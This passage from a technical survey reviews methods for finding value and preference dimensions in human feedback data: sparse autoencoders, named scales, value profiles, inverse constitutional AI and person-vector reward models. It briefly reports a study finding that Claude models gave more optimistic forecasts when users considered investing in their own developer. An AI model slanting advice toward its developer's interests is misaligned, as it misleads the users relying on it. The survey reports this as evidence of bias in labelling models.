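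In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) trained a separate autoencoder on each of seven preference datasets. Each autoencoder has 32 features, about four of which are active in a typical pair. Autoencoders used to interpret language models' internals often have tens of thousands of features, but Movva and colleagues found that adding more here mostly produced near-duplicates. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, because text embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is right. They also removed non-English conversations. Like PCA, the method finds features without using people's choices.

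In the second step, a language model describes each feature. Given five pairs in which the feature is strongly active, it proposes what distinguishes the replies, such as "uses emojis". Another model, which is not shown the activations, then labels which reply in each of 300 new pairs fits the description better. The description's fidelity is the correlation between these labels and the activations. Movva and colleagues generate five descriptions per feature, keep the one with the highest fidelity and discard the feature if that correlation is not statistically significant.

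On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed. When Movva and colleagues applied the same procedure to the first 32 principal components, only 4.9 passed, compared with 12.7 for single coordinates of the embedding. This is a strong argument for sparsity if the aim is to name the dimensions. However, with 300 pairs, a feature needs a correlation of only about 0.18 to pass, and the average fidelity was 0.33. A description like "emphasizes sustainability" may therefore capture only part of what activates the feature. Movva and colleagues treat the descriptions as a starting point for looking at the data.

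The third step brings in the choices. For each feature j, a logistic regression estimates

log-odds(A chosen) = α + β_j a_j + γℓ

where a_j is the feature's activation and ℓ is the number of words in A minus the number in B. Long replies tend to contain more examples, headings and caveats. Without the length term, people who simply liked long replies would seem to like all of these. To make the coefficients easier to read, Movva and colleagues convert them into a change in win rate, the average difference in A's predicted chance of winning between pairs where A has more of the feature and pairs where B does, with length held constant. The estimate is still a correlation, as they point out, because other differences between the replies may be responsible.

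### Measurable and expressed preferences

Movva and colleagues call the features that vary between paired replies a dataset's measurable preferences, and the features that predict which reply people choose its expressed preferences. If both replies in every pair are secular, the data cannot measure a preference for secular over traditional answers, however strong that preference is among annotators. The Dutch survey with no suitable item for power had the same problem. In these terms, principal components also describe measurable preferences.

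PRISM and Community Alignment show that the differences between replies depend on how developers produce them. Both projects asked participants for conversations about values. PRISM's replies came from many language models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment had one model write four replies reflecting diverse values, and these differed more in content, for example between luxury and budget recommendations. Researchers can run the first two steps before paying anyone to choose, to check whether the replies differ in the ways they want to study.

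Preferences sometimes conflict between datasets. On LMArena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered a reply's win rate by 31 percentage points, the largest effect of any feature there. In HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons that Anthropic collected to train a helpful and harmless assistant, engaging with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing lowered the win rate by 14 points. Jokes and informality also helped replies on Reddit but hurt them in PRISM. These reversals do not necessarily mean that the groups hold opposite values, because the prompts, instructions and available replies also differed.

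A reward model can learn a preference against refusals whatever its cause. One model trained on LMArena data picked the safe reply in only 8.9 per cent of a benchmark's safety tests, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Movva and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected replies in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. After retraining, the model picked the safe reply in 46.2 per cent of the tests, with no clear loss on other tasks.

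### Do the features explain the choices?

Movva and colleagues tested how much the features capture by using them to predict choices and measuring the AUC. This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen pair in which A won than to one in which B won, so 0.5 is chance. The features averaged 0.672 over five datasets, against 0.766 for a black-box reward model, which is about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over chance. The proportion ranged from 93 per cent on LMArena to 30 per cent on HH-RLHF, where four active features evidently miss most of what a larger model can use. The predictions use the features' activations, not their descriptions, so these results don't test whether the descriptions are accurate.

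A second test compared the descriptions with annotators' written explanations of their choices. For 5,000 comparisons from Community Alignment, a language model judged whether the explanation mentioned any of the active features. It found a match in 60.4 per cent of cases, against 33.3 per cent for four randomly chosen inactive features. The descriptions clearly capture something that people notice. But the matching did not account for direction, so an annotator who praised a reply's concern for sustainability would match a feature described as not mentioning sustainability. Active features also describe how the replies differ, and annotators would probably mention some of those differences even if something else had decided their choice.

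Three outside machine-learning researchers rated 47 features that predicted choices. By the median rating, all 47 had a clear meaning and 41 would help someone understand what people prefer. The researchers did not assess whether the descriptions of the features were accurate. Movva and colleagues found similar features in HH-RLHF when they changed the random seed or the embedding model, so the features are probably not accidents of one training run.

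### How many are values?

Community Alignment is the most favourable case for finding value dimensions, because its replies were meant to differ in values. The table lists the ten features with the largest effects in that dataset, and the last column groups them by what their descriptions refer to.

| Feature | Change in win rate | Share of pairs | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose instead of lists | −48 | 16% | Format |
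| Direct, practical answer without ethical or systemic critique | +36 | 24% | Manner of answering |
| Prose without an outline or letter template | −35 | 10% | Format |
| Emphasizes sustainability | −34 | 13% | Possible value |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −25 | 27% | Mixed |
| Does not emphasize community or social ties | +20 | 17% | Possible value |
| Does not emphasize technological solutions | +19 | 11% | Topic |
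| Actionable steps instead of advice about mindset | +17 | 15% | Manner of answering |
| Traditional, cautious choices that respect authority | +17 | 20% | Possible value |
| Avoids economic or financial framing | +14 | 7% | Topic |

Of the 31 features with usable descriptions in this dataset, about 12 describe something that could be a lasting concern, if we generously include luxury, learning and thrift. LMArena, HH-RLHF, PRISM and Reddit together have 94 features with usable descriptions. Around 15 of these concern harmful or sexual content, refusals, or taking sides on contested questions, which at least relate to values. Nearly all the others describe format, length, tone, topic or how directly the reply answers. Someone else might classify a few features differently, but features about style and manner would still be much more common.

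A feature that names a value may not measure how much people care about that value. The examples suggest that the figure for sustainability reflects a preference for relevant replies rather than a dislike of sustainability. People asking for an elegant outfit or help with a first website got replies about thrift shops and renewable-energy hosting, and they chose replies that kept to the question. Dislike also seems unlikely because 75 per cent of Community Alignment's annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left.

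Formatting also produced the largest disagreement between individuals. Movva and colleagues let each feature's coefficient vary by annotator. The coefficient for prose instead of lists had a standard deviation of 0.42, almost twice that of the next feature, and they estimate that 18 per cent of annotators prefer prose. A latent-variable model of these annotators' disagreements would therefore recover a formatting dimension before one for values such as tradition or equality.

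### Features and experts inside reward models

Other researchers build interpretable dimensions into the reward model itself. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents SARM, a model that computes its score as a weighted sum of sparse features learned beforehand from ordinary text. One feature with a positive weight is labeled "ethical considerations", but the passages that activate it include "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) selects the features that best separate preferred from rejected replies. For truthfulness, four of the ten strongest features were directly about whether statements are correct, while others concerned things like joking or summarizing. *From Weights to Words* (2026) instead starts with people's stated reasons, which a language model condenses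 into named dimensions.

Mixture-of-experts reward models contain several small scorers, called experts, and a router that uses the prompt to weight their scores. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary training leaves the experts much alike. When training rewarded the router for relying on few experts and the experts for disagreeing, the experts specialised. One handled competition mathematics, another requests for personal advice, and several handled harmful requests. These specialities are types of request, not values, since two people with opposite values could both ask for personal advice.

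Wang and colleagues also compared their specialized experts with the sparse-autoencoder methods on a dataset they chose themselves. The experts predicted 83.8 per cent of choices, SARM 75.7 per cent, and the features of Movva and colleagues 60.4 per cent. This last method is at a disadvantage in the comparison because the dataset includes mathematics and other questions with right answers, which Movva and colleagues had deliberately left out.

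## Value dimensions stated in ordinary language

Several newer methods use a sentence or a named scale as the latent variable. They start with words, such as "privacy" or "prefers short answers", and then estimate how much of that quality each option has, or how much it matters to each person. Sparse autoencoders work in the opposite order. They find a feature first, and a language model then describes it, but the description often fits only loosely.

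Starting with dimensions stated in words also makes it easier to infer why a person chose one option over another. Two options can differ in thousands of ways, and a Bradley–Terry model that works on embeddings treats every difference as an equally plausible reason for the choice. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas give the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. The student is far more likely to have chosen Brown for its small classes than for its earlier place in the alphabet. Language models can draw this distinction because they are trained on many examples of people explaining their choices. This prior knowledge can narrow the search to a few plausible reasons, which matters most when a person has made only a few choices.

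### Building scales from reasons

Wojtowicz and colleagues build their dimensions in five stages. They start with a collection of options, such as possible actions in moral dilemmas, and need no record of what anyone chose. In the first stage, they draw 100 pairs of options, some with similar embeddings and some with very different ones. In the second, they use a language model to list five reasons that people in a large, diverse group might have for choosing each option, which gives 1,000 reasons. Each reason has to be general enough to apply to other pairs, such as "Drawn to slow-building atmospheric tension" rather than a remark about one film.

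In the third stage, the model merges the reasons into about 50 themes, then merges the themes into a short list of dimensions, each with a name and a description of its two ends. For moral dilemmas, for example, the "privacy" dimension runs from sharing personal experiences publicly to keeping them private.

The fourth stage scores the options. For each dimension k, the language model compares pairs of options and judges which has more of the quality. It sees each pair in both orders, and only consistent verdicts count. The scores s_k are the ones that minimize

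Σ −log σ((2y_ij − 1)(s_k(i) − s_k(j)))

where σ is the logistic function and y_ij is 1 if option i has more of the quality, 0 if option j does, and ½ if the difference is negligible. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, except that a language model makes the comparisons and they concern a single quality. As the formula stands, a "negligible" verdict adds the same constant whatever the scores are, so it does nothing to pull the two options together.

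These scores cover only the options that the model has judged. The fifth stage therefore looks for a direction v_k in the embedding space that reproduces them:

v_k = argmin_v Σ_i (s_k(i) − v·h_i)² + α_k‖v‖²

Here h_i is the embedding of option i, a list of 4,096 numbers, and the penalty α_k‖v‖² helps prevent overfitting to a small collection. After scaling v_k to unit length, a researcher can compute how far any two options, even new ones, differ on the dimension as v_k·z, where z is their difference vector.

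Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the method to four collections and measured coverage, the share of the variance in difference vectors that the named dimensions capture. They call this choice variance, but it describes how the options differ, not what people choose. The last column of the table, derived from their figures, gives the largest share that any set of the same number of dimensions could capture. Principal component analysis achieves this maximum.

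| Collection | Dimensions | Coverage | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 actions in moral dilemmas | 10 | 15.1% | 26% |
| 100 films | 10 | 14.6% | 31% |
| 100 wines | 15 | 17.2% | 32% |
| 50 AI responses | 15 | 6.2% | 43% |

Low coverage need not be a fault, since many differences between two texts are irrelevant to anyone's choice. Still, the AI responses stand out on coverage, and their dimensions also overlap far more than the others. This overlap is unsurprising, since the list includes both conciseness and efficiency, and both actionability and practicality. Most of the 15 dimensions describe style or usefulness. Only sustainability and community focus clearly name possible values, and both also appeared among the sparse-autoencoder features of Community Alignment. The dilemmas produced more dimensions that could be values, including moral integrity, social harmony, adherence to tradition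 and financial prudence. The dimensions therefore depend a good deal on the material, even when the same language model supplies the reasons.

### Predicting choices and editing the inferences

Two preregistered experiments tested the dimensions on people, 450 of them with moral dilemmas and 449 with films. Each participant made 20 choices, either between two actions ("Which action is more ethical or understandable?") or between two films to watch. The model then estimated the participant's person vector w, ten weights in all, by minimizing

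−Σ_t log σ(w·u_t) + (λ/2)‖w‖² + (μ/2)‖w − w̄‖²

For each choice t, u_t lists how far the chosen option exceeded the rejected one on each dimension. The second term keeps the weights small. The third pulls them towards w̄, which summarizes any corrections the participant made, and μ sets the strength of that pull. To measure accuracy, Wojtowicz and colleagues left out each choice in turn, fitted the model to the rest, and predicted the omitted choice.

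About a third of the participants only made choices. For them, the named dimensions predicted choices more accurately than ten random directions did, by 8.1 percentage points on dilemmas and 6.8 on films. Random directions are a weak baseline because ten out of 4,096 capture only about 0.2 per cent of the variance on average, and so miss nearly everything that distinguishes the options. Principal components are a fairer test. The named dimensions did better than the components on dilemmas and about equally well on films. The film result therefore shows that readable dimensions can replace unreadable ones without loss of accuracy, but the gain over random directions is not evidence that knowing people's likely reasons improves prediction for films.

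The other participants saw three inferences after each choice, such as "You prioritize moral integrity". One group could keep or delete each inference, and another could change its strength on a five-level scale. At the end, everyone in these groups compared two summaries of their preferences, one that used their edits and one that ignored them. The table shows the effect of the edits. Positive summary ratings mean that participants preferred the summary that used their edits.

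| Form of editing | Accuracy, dilemmas | Accuracy, films | Summary rating, dilemmas | Summary rating, films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep or delete | +4.5 points | −0.7 points | +0.47 | +1.07 |
| Change the strength | +2.3 points | +2.6 points | +0.64 | +1.37 |

Editing helped most when the model had seen few choices. Letting participants keep or delete inferences about films did not improve prediction (the loss of 0.7 points could be due to chance), yet they clearly preferred the summaries that used their edits and rated the resulting predictions as more accurate.

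The mismatch is probably wider than the table suggests. Wojtowicz and colleagues computed these accuracy gains using values of λ and μ chosen by cross-validation after the experiment, but the summaries used values fixed beforehand. With those original values, neither form of editing reliably improved prediction for films, yet participants still preferred the edited summaries. Participants may simply have recognized what they had just told the program, so a person's agreement with a summary is weak evidence that its weights are right.

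### Nineteen attributes on Reddit

Researchers can also choose the scales in advance. In *PrefPalette*, Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025) started with 19 attributes: nine norms of communication, such as politeness, sarcasm and verbosity, and Schwartz's ten values. To teach a small model to recognize an attribute such as tradition in Reddit comments, they had a much larger model rewrite real comments to express more or less of it while keeping everything else the same. The small model learned to score the stronger version above the weaker one. The rewrites are meant to separate attributes that tend to occur together in natural comments, such as formality and verbosity, because a model trained only on natural comments could confuse them.

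A second model predicts which of two comments under a post received more net votes. It combines its own representation of the comment with those of the 19 attribute models:

h_combined = h_comment + Σ_i α_i h_i, where the weights α_i are positive and add up to 1

The weights depend on the comment and its context, and averaging them over a community gives that community's profile. On r/AskHistorians, where users expect thorough answers, verbosity and stimulation had the most weight. On r/RoastMe, where people post photographs of themselves for strangers to insult, directness and sarcasm did. Because the weights cannot be negative, they show how much an attribute matters but not whether the community likes it.

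PrefPalette predicted 84.9 per cent of the votes across 45 communities, compared with 57.9 per cent for GPT-4o, which had not been trained on these communities' votes. Li and colleagues report a 46.6 per cent improvement, which is relative to GPT-4o's score; the difference is 27 percentage points. The best trained alternative reached 83.7 per cent without any attributes. Adding only Schwartz's ten values raised that to 84.4 per cent, and adding only the nine norms raised it to 84.5. All 19 attributes together added 1.2 points, less than half the gain from giving a basic reward model information about when comments appeared, which raised its accuracy from 80.9 to 83.7 per cent.

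The profiles also need some caution because an attribute model's internal representation h_i can carry information about a comment besides the attribute it is named after. When Li and colleagues supplied only the attribute scores, accuracy was 84.0 per cent, so most of the small improvement depended on the fuller representations. They credit the improvement to the way the model weights attributes by context, but the extra information could also contribute. Some of the weights are also hard to believe, such as those for r/2meirl4meirl, a forum for bleak jokes about one's own life, where the most important attributes were tradition and humour.

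### Short texts about one person

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) uses a value profile, a short text, in place of a person vector. One language model, the encoder, reads some of a person's ratings and writes a description of the values that might explain them. A second, the decoder, reads the description and predicts how the same person rated other items. Only the decoder is trained, partly so that the encoder's descriptions remain ordinary English and don't become a code that only the decoder can use. A profile can include exceptions and combinations, such as "Economically Conservative, but Populist on Trade", which would take at least two scales to express because each scale measures only one quality.

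To find out how much a profile is worth, Sorensen and colleagues train one decoder with the description g and another without it, and compare their errors on people neither has seen:

I(g) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, g)

Each H is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the decoder gave to the person's actual rating y of item x. Suppose the decoder gives the correct rating a probability of 0.50 every time without any information about the person, 0.70 with the person's earlier ratings, and 0.65 with only the profile. The earlier ratings then reduce H by log 0.70 − log 0.50 = 0.34 and the profile reduces it by 0.26, so the profile has kept 78 per cent of the useful information.

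In the experiments, profiles written by the best encoder, Gemini 1.5 Pro, kept over 70 per cent of what the decoder could learn from the earlier ratings on each of the four large datasets. Those ratings may themselves leave much of a person's behaviour unexplained. One of the datasets, ValuePrism, contains no individual people. Each of its "raters" is a single value, right or duty, along with judgements about what it implies. The result for people therefore rests on a survey of American political opinion, a set of hate-speech ratings and a set of ratings of toxic chatbot conversations.

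Profiles carried more information than demographics in four of the five datasets that had both, although two of the four were small and gave noisy results. The exception was the opinion survey, where the demographics included political affiliation. Sorting people by profile also worked better than sorting them by their most informative demographic trait. For the toxicity ratings, just two profiles kept 60 per cent of the information, and they differed mainly in how easily the rater took offence. That difference is real, but it is closer to a threshold for using the word "toxic" than to a lasting concern such as security or tradition.

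A description could help the decoder for reasons unrelated to its meaning. To check, Sorensen and colleagues gave Gemini two profiles and two sets of predictions and asked it to match them. In one example, about a decision not to get a vaccine, the decoder gave the answer "moral" a probability of 92 per cent with a profile that stressed individual liberty and 3 per cent with one that stressed the collective good. Gemini matched between 80 and 96 per cent of cases correctly, depending on the dataset. Sorensen and colleagues used the pairs of profiles whose predictions differed most, so these were probably easy cases. The researchers also did not ask the people described whether they recognized themselves.

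Other researchers have since trained the encoder too. *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to reward profiles from which a model can correctly predict a user's next choice. This reward favours whatever text best predicts choices, whether or not it describes a value.

### Written principles for a whole dataset

Constitutional AI is a method of training a language model with feedback from an AI that follows a written list of principles, the constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start from the comparisons and try to recover a list that would explain them. If p_o stands for the original choices and p_M(c) for the choices that language model M makes when it follows constitution c, the aim is to find

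argmax_c agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), with at most n principles in c

For each comparison, a language model proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output". The program groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group. The model then applies every remaining principle to the comparisons, voting for one response or marking the principle as irrelevant. The program drops principles that apply to fewer than a tenth of the comparisons by default, then ranks the rest by their correct votes minus their incorrect ones. The top n principles become the constitution.

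The main test used AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons by human annotators. GPT-4o already matched most of these choices, so Findeis and colleagues also reversed them all to test whether the method could recover preferences contrary to the model's usual choices. Without a constitution, GPT-4o matched 27 per cent of the reversed choices. With a constitution derived from 65 comparisons, it matched 66 per cent of new reversed choices, close to the 73 per cent it would have matched by always reversing its usual answer. GPT-3.5-Turbo, given the same constitution, did no better than chance.

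The principles also described habits that annotators may not have noticed in themselves. A principle favouring numbered lists matched 73 per cent of the choices where it was relevant in AlpacaEval and 72 per cent in PRISM. Another, favouring neutrality over information, matched 58 per cent of relevant choices in PRISM but only 41 per cent in Chatbot Arena (later LMArena). Findeis and colleagues do not claim that annotators followed these rules, since different constitutions can explain the same choices equally well. They also wrote constitutions for two individual users, but they had only nine comparisons for one and twelve for the other, and kept none for testing.

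A list of principles lacks the weights that a person vector would supply. If one principle favours short answers and another favours detail, the list does not rank them. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of applying the same principles. In one, a language model read the whole list and chose a response. In the other, each principle had one vote and the majority won. The two methods agreed on only 73 per cent of comparisons. The language model was more accurate, at 64.5 per cent against 60.7, but some of that advantage may have come from its own judgement rather than the principles.

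### The labelling model's own view of values

The most common objection to all these methods is that a language model proposes the reasons, writes the profiles or determines what counts as traditional, so the dimensions may reflect the model's assumptions about what people value. This objection applies especially to Weights to words, because one model supplies the reasons, condenses them and scores the options before any participant makes a choice, so the ten dimensions would be the same whoever took part.

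Some evidence suggests that models' views are slanted. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared three leading models' advice on personal dilemmas with survey data from ten countries and found the advice too individualist overall, most of all for Nigeria. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that Claude models rated an AI bubble as less likely to burst when the user was considering an investment in Anthropic, their developer, than when the user was considering one in OpenAI. These studies concern models' advice and forecasts, and a model could favour individualism in its own advice but still describe a traditional person accurately.

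Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, tested how well a language model could infer people's values from conversation. Twenty people chatted with a bot for a month, and the model used the conversations to predict their answers to Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire. The predictions matched their answers moderately well but overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition. An individualist bias in the model could explain these errors, but so could people seldom bringing up tradition in casual chats, and a sample of 20 is too small to tell which.

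*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) cites earlier work in which models labelling texts for Schwartz's values agreed with the human consensus more often than individual annotators did. This is reassuring for ordinary cases but less so for unusual ones, because a labeller that always gave the majority's reading would score very well on this test and miss every minority reading.

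The developers of these methods have partial remedies. The reversed AlpacaEval choices show that a capable model can apply principles it would not choose itself, although a complete reversal is easier to spot than a subtle difference in values. Clifford and colleagues rewrote vague principles using examples where those principles had failed. Majority voting then became nearly as accurate as the language model, at 64.6 per cent against 65.5, so the model's judgement was less necessary for combining the principles. Interpreting them remained a problem. When two different models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed on which response it favoured only about 73 per cent of the time, both before and after the rewriting. But one model agreed with itself on a second run only 81 per cent of the time, so most of this disagreement seems to come from inconsistency rather than different views.

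The decoder tests value profiles by using them to predict real people's ratings, so a wrong description should predict badly. But when two different values would explain the same ratings, both descriptions may predict equally well, and Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that the encoder may then pick one arbitrarily. They suggest letting people correct their profiles or write their own. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly validate their attributes with human annotations.

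Poole and Jahanbakhsh avoid part of the problem by taking each person's weights from the 57-item questionnaire. A language model only rates the relevance r_v of each value to a request as 0, 0.5 or 1. They multiply this rating by the person's centred score u_v, and the two values with the highest products guide the reply. A biased model could still rate tradition as irrelevant to a question about moving away for work, but it could not change the person's score for tradition.

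Wojtowicz and colleagues say that their dimensions may inherit the labelling model's biases and that they have not compared these dimensions with an independent list of values. Participants could correct the model's inferences about them, but only on dimensions it had already proposed. Someone who chose an action out of religious duty could delete "You prioritize efficiency" but could not add religious duty as the reason.

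## Latent variables that differ from person to person

Principal components come from the ways replies differ, and scales stated in ordinary language come from a language model's suggestions. Neither method requires data on who made each choice, but disagreement between people is also evidence about value dimensions. If the same annotators repeatedly split in the same way over the same kinds of replies, some quality of those replies probably matters more to one group than to the other. Several recent models use this evidence to learn the dimensions and a vector for each person together.

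### Weighted sums of shared rewards

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, give everyone the same small set of base reward functions and let only the weights differ. Person p's score for reply x is

r_p(x) = w_p1 R_1(x) + w_p2 R_2(x) + … + w_pK R_K(x)

This is the sum that gave Ana and Ben their scores, except that no one has specified that R_1 should represent candour. Training has to find base rewards that, with suitable weights, explain everyone's choices.

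The idea comes from recommender systems, which predict one customer's tastes from other customers' ratings. The scores form a table P with a row for each person and a column for each reply. If K base rewards are enough to explain the scores, P is the product WR of two thin tables, where W holds each person's weights and R holds each reply's base rewards. For Ana and Ben, W has the rows (1, 0.5) and (0.2, 1.4), R has the columns (2, 0) and (0, 1), and their product gives the four scores in the earlier example. This saves nothing with two people, but with 1,000 people, 10,000 replies and five base rewards, the thin tables contain 55,000 numbers while P contains ten million, so we can estimate much of P from a modest number of comparisons.

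A chatbot can produce too many replies to store a column for each. LoRe therefore computes a reply's base rewards from its embedding h, as R(x) = Ah, where A has K rows of 4,096 numbers. Each row is a direction in the embedding space, like a principal component, but training fits it to people's choices.

LoRe also requires each person's weights to be non-negative and to add up to 1, so it models each person as a weighted average of the base rewards. Suppose one base reward is Ana's scoring rule and another is Ben's. The model can then represent anyone between them, such as a person who weights candour at 0.6 and kindness at 0.95. It would need another base reward to represent Cleo, whose weights of 2 and 2.5 lie outside that range. A later replication reports that a preprocessing bug affected LoRe's originally published accuracies, so those figures are not good evidence of how well the method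 works.

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, use the same sum but allow negative weights. Their method, PReF, takes a table of observed choices with a row for each person and a column for each pair of replies. Learning the weights and base rewards at once is unstable, because each depends on the other. PReF therefore starts with singular value decomposition, which finds the two thin tables whose product comes closest to the table of choices. It then adjusts the weights and base rewards so that the Bradley–Terry probabilities fit the observed choices, with a penalty on large weights.

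Neither method has a separate term for what everybody likes, so one of the base rewards may measure general quality. That reward would have about the same weight for each person, so it would not be a dimension on which people differ.

### Fitting a new person

Once the base rewards are fixed, PReF has to estimate only K weights for a new person. It uses the same kind of logistic regression that Wojtowicz and colleagues used for their participants, but without the term for corrections. In PReF's regression, β sets the strength of the penalty on large weights, and u_t lists the differences between the chosen and rejected replies on the base rewards in comparison t. Unlike the joint fitting, this problem has a single best answer.

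Some comparisons are much more useful than others. Imagine that the base rewards are candour and kindness, and that a new user has compared one candid reply with one kind reply, so u = (1, −1). The choice shows something about which quality she prefers but nothing about how much she cares about the two together. PReF looks for the pair with the largest uᵀH⁻¹u, where

H = Σ_t p_t(1 − p_t) u_t u_tᵀ + βI

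and p_t is the predicted probability of the choice in comparison t. If that probability is still close to one half and β is 0.1, another candid-against-kind pair has a value of about 3.3. A pair in which one reply has both qualities and the other has neither has a value of 20, so that is the next question to ask. With simulated users, 15 questions chosen in this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

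Shenfeld and colleagues also recruited 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer made 15 comparisons, from which the program estimated their weights, and then 15 more between a reply from GPT-4o and a version of it revised to suit those weights. The revised version had a win rate of 67 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 57 to 77).

This shows that the volunteers liked the revisions, but the revisions may not have been very personal. Nobody judged replies revised to suit someone else, so a taste that most of the volunteers shared could explain part of the result. The base rewards also came from choices that GPT-4o made while playing 84 users with stylistic traits such as formality, humour and a liking for short answers.

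The reliance on simulated users comes partly from a lack of suitable data. PReF needs many people to judge the same pairs, which PRISM's participants did not do. So for their PRISM experiments, Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4o play the participants based on their survey answers, with 50 simulated people judging each pair. Community Alignment does include some pairs that multiple real people judged.

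### An encoder for past choices

The approach that introduced person-specific latent vectors to this line of work replaces the fitting step with a neural network. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train two networks together. The encoder takes a person's past comparisons D_p and produces a probability distribution over a latent vector z, with a mean μ and a variance σ² for each coordinate. It produces a distribution because a handful of choices leaves a good deal of doubt about the person. The decoder takes a reply and a value of z and gives the reply a score r(x, z), so that

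P(A over B | z) = σ(r(A, z) − r(B, z))

Here σ(·) is the logistic function. The decoder can make one coordinate of z matter for medical questions and have no effect on poems, so the coordinates are not weights in a sum. This makes the model more flexible than a weighted sum but harder to interpret.

Ideally, training would make people's choices as probable as possible. Since nobody observes z, that would mean averaging over every value it could take, which is impractical. Variational preference learning instead maximizes

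E[log P(chosen over rejected | z)] − β KL(q(z | D_p) ‖ N(0, I))

where q is the encoder's distribution and E averages over people, their comparisons and values of z drawn from q. The first term is high when z helps the decoder predict what the person chose.

The second term penalizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of q from a standard normal distribution, which is the model's prior for a person with no observed choices. For one coordinate, the divergence equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²). An encoder that has learned nothing about a person returns μ = 0 and σ² = 1, which gives a divergence of zero. If it returns μ = 1 and σ² = 0.25, the divergence is 0.82. The coefficient β sets the weight of this penalty, so the encoder should include information about a person only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the added penalty. This discourages the model from memorizing individuals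 and keeps new people's vectors in a region covered by the decoder's training.

Poddar and colleagues tested variational preference learning on simulated users, half of whom always preferred the more helpful reply and half the more honest one. They kept only pairs of replies on which the two types could disagree. A reward model based on GPT-2 that gave each reply the same score for every user was right 50 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for variational preference learning. With four types of user, the figures were 53 and 61 per cent. The two-type test strongly favours a latent variable, because a shared score can do no better than chance and z only has to record which of two groups a user belongs to.

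An encoder can handle a new person in one pass, without fitting, and its variances show what is still uncertain. Poddar and colleagues used this uncertainty to choose questions in simulated robot tasks, which halved the number they needed. However, the encoder may make poor use of extra evidence. When Shenfeld and colleagues compared variational preference learning with PReF on simulated users, the former scored 78 per cent after five answers and 80 per cent after twenty, while PReF rose from 77 to 85 per cent.

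### When the model ignores the person vector

Training can also end in posterior collapse, where the encoder returns the same distribution for everyone. The penalty falls to zero and the decoder works without z, leaving an ordinary reward model with an unused input. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that this happened often in variational preference learning and suggest two causes. The encoder has to compress long, ambiguous texts into one short vector, so z is mostly noise early in training. The decoder also receives the full prompt and reply, and can predict many choices from those alone.

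To detect collapse, Kim and Kim create an opposite for each user by swapping the chosen and rejected replies in every comparison. In a weighted-sum model, this would turn the person vector w into −w, because 1 − σ(w·u) = σ(−w·u). They found that the swap has a similar effect on a working encoder, where the mean μ changes sign and the variances stay the same. The swap doesn't change the output of a collapsed encoder.

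Swap-guided preference learning turns this test into a training signal by adding the loss

½(1 + cos(μ, μ_swap)) + η · ½(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap))

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, ℓ lists the logarithms of the variances and η balances the two parts. The first part is 0 when the means point in opposite directions and 1 when they point the same way. The method also passes z through a "flow", a series of shifts and rescalings that can bend the normal distribution into a more complicated shape, for example with several peaks. Information that reverses under the swap controls the shifts, and information that stays the same controls the rescaling. Finally, the decoder uses z to adjust the reply's embedding, which lets z have more influence for some users than for others.

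The table gives results with Llama-3.1-8B and simulated users of two or four types. A coordinate is active if its mean varies noticeably from user to user.

| Method | Accuracy, two types | Active coordinates, two types | Accuracy, four types | Active coordinates, four types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 62.6% | – | 57.4% | – |
| Variational preference learning | 62.7% | 91% | 57.1% | 0% |
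| Swap-guided preference learning | 63.7% | 97% | 62.2% | 96% |

With four types, the original method collapsed completely and the new one gained about five points. With two types, the original method kept 91 per cent of its coordinates active but still predicted no better than a model without a person vector. Avoiding collapse is necessary but not sufficient, since a vector can vary between people without containing anything useful about their preferences. The size of the penalty does not fully explain collapse, because on the two-type data the vector collapsed at the smallest of three values of β but remained active at the middle one.

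The swap loss has a weakness. A reversed user prefers unhelpful replies to helpful ones, which hardly any real user does. An encoder could therefore satisfy the loss without distinguishing real users from one another, by returning one vector for all of them and its negative for all reversed users. Something like this may have happened when Kim and Kim used the swap loss alone on the four-type data, since accuracy was 57.2 per cent and no coordinate was active. The flow alone reached 59.1 per cent, and the two together reached 62.1. But the flow also reached 62.1 per cent with the adjustable decoder and no swap loss, so the swap loss is not essential to the improvement. In tests with a smaller Llama model, the gain over an ordinary reward model shrank to 1.2 points when each user supplied only two to four comparisons.

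### Thirty-two numbers from survey answers

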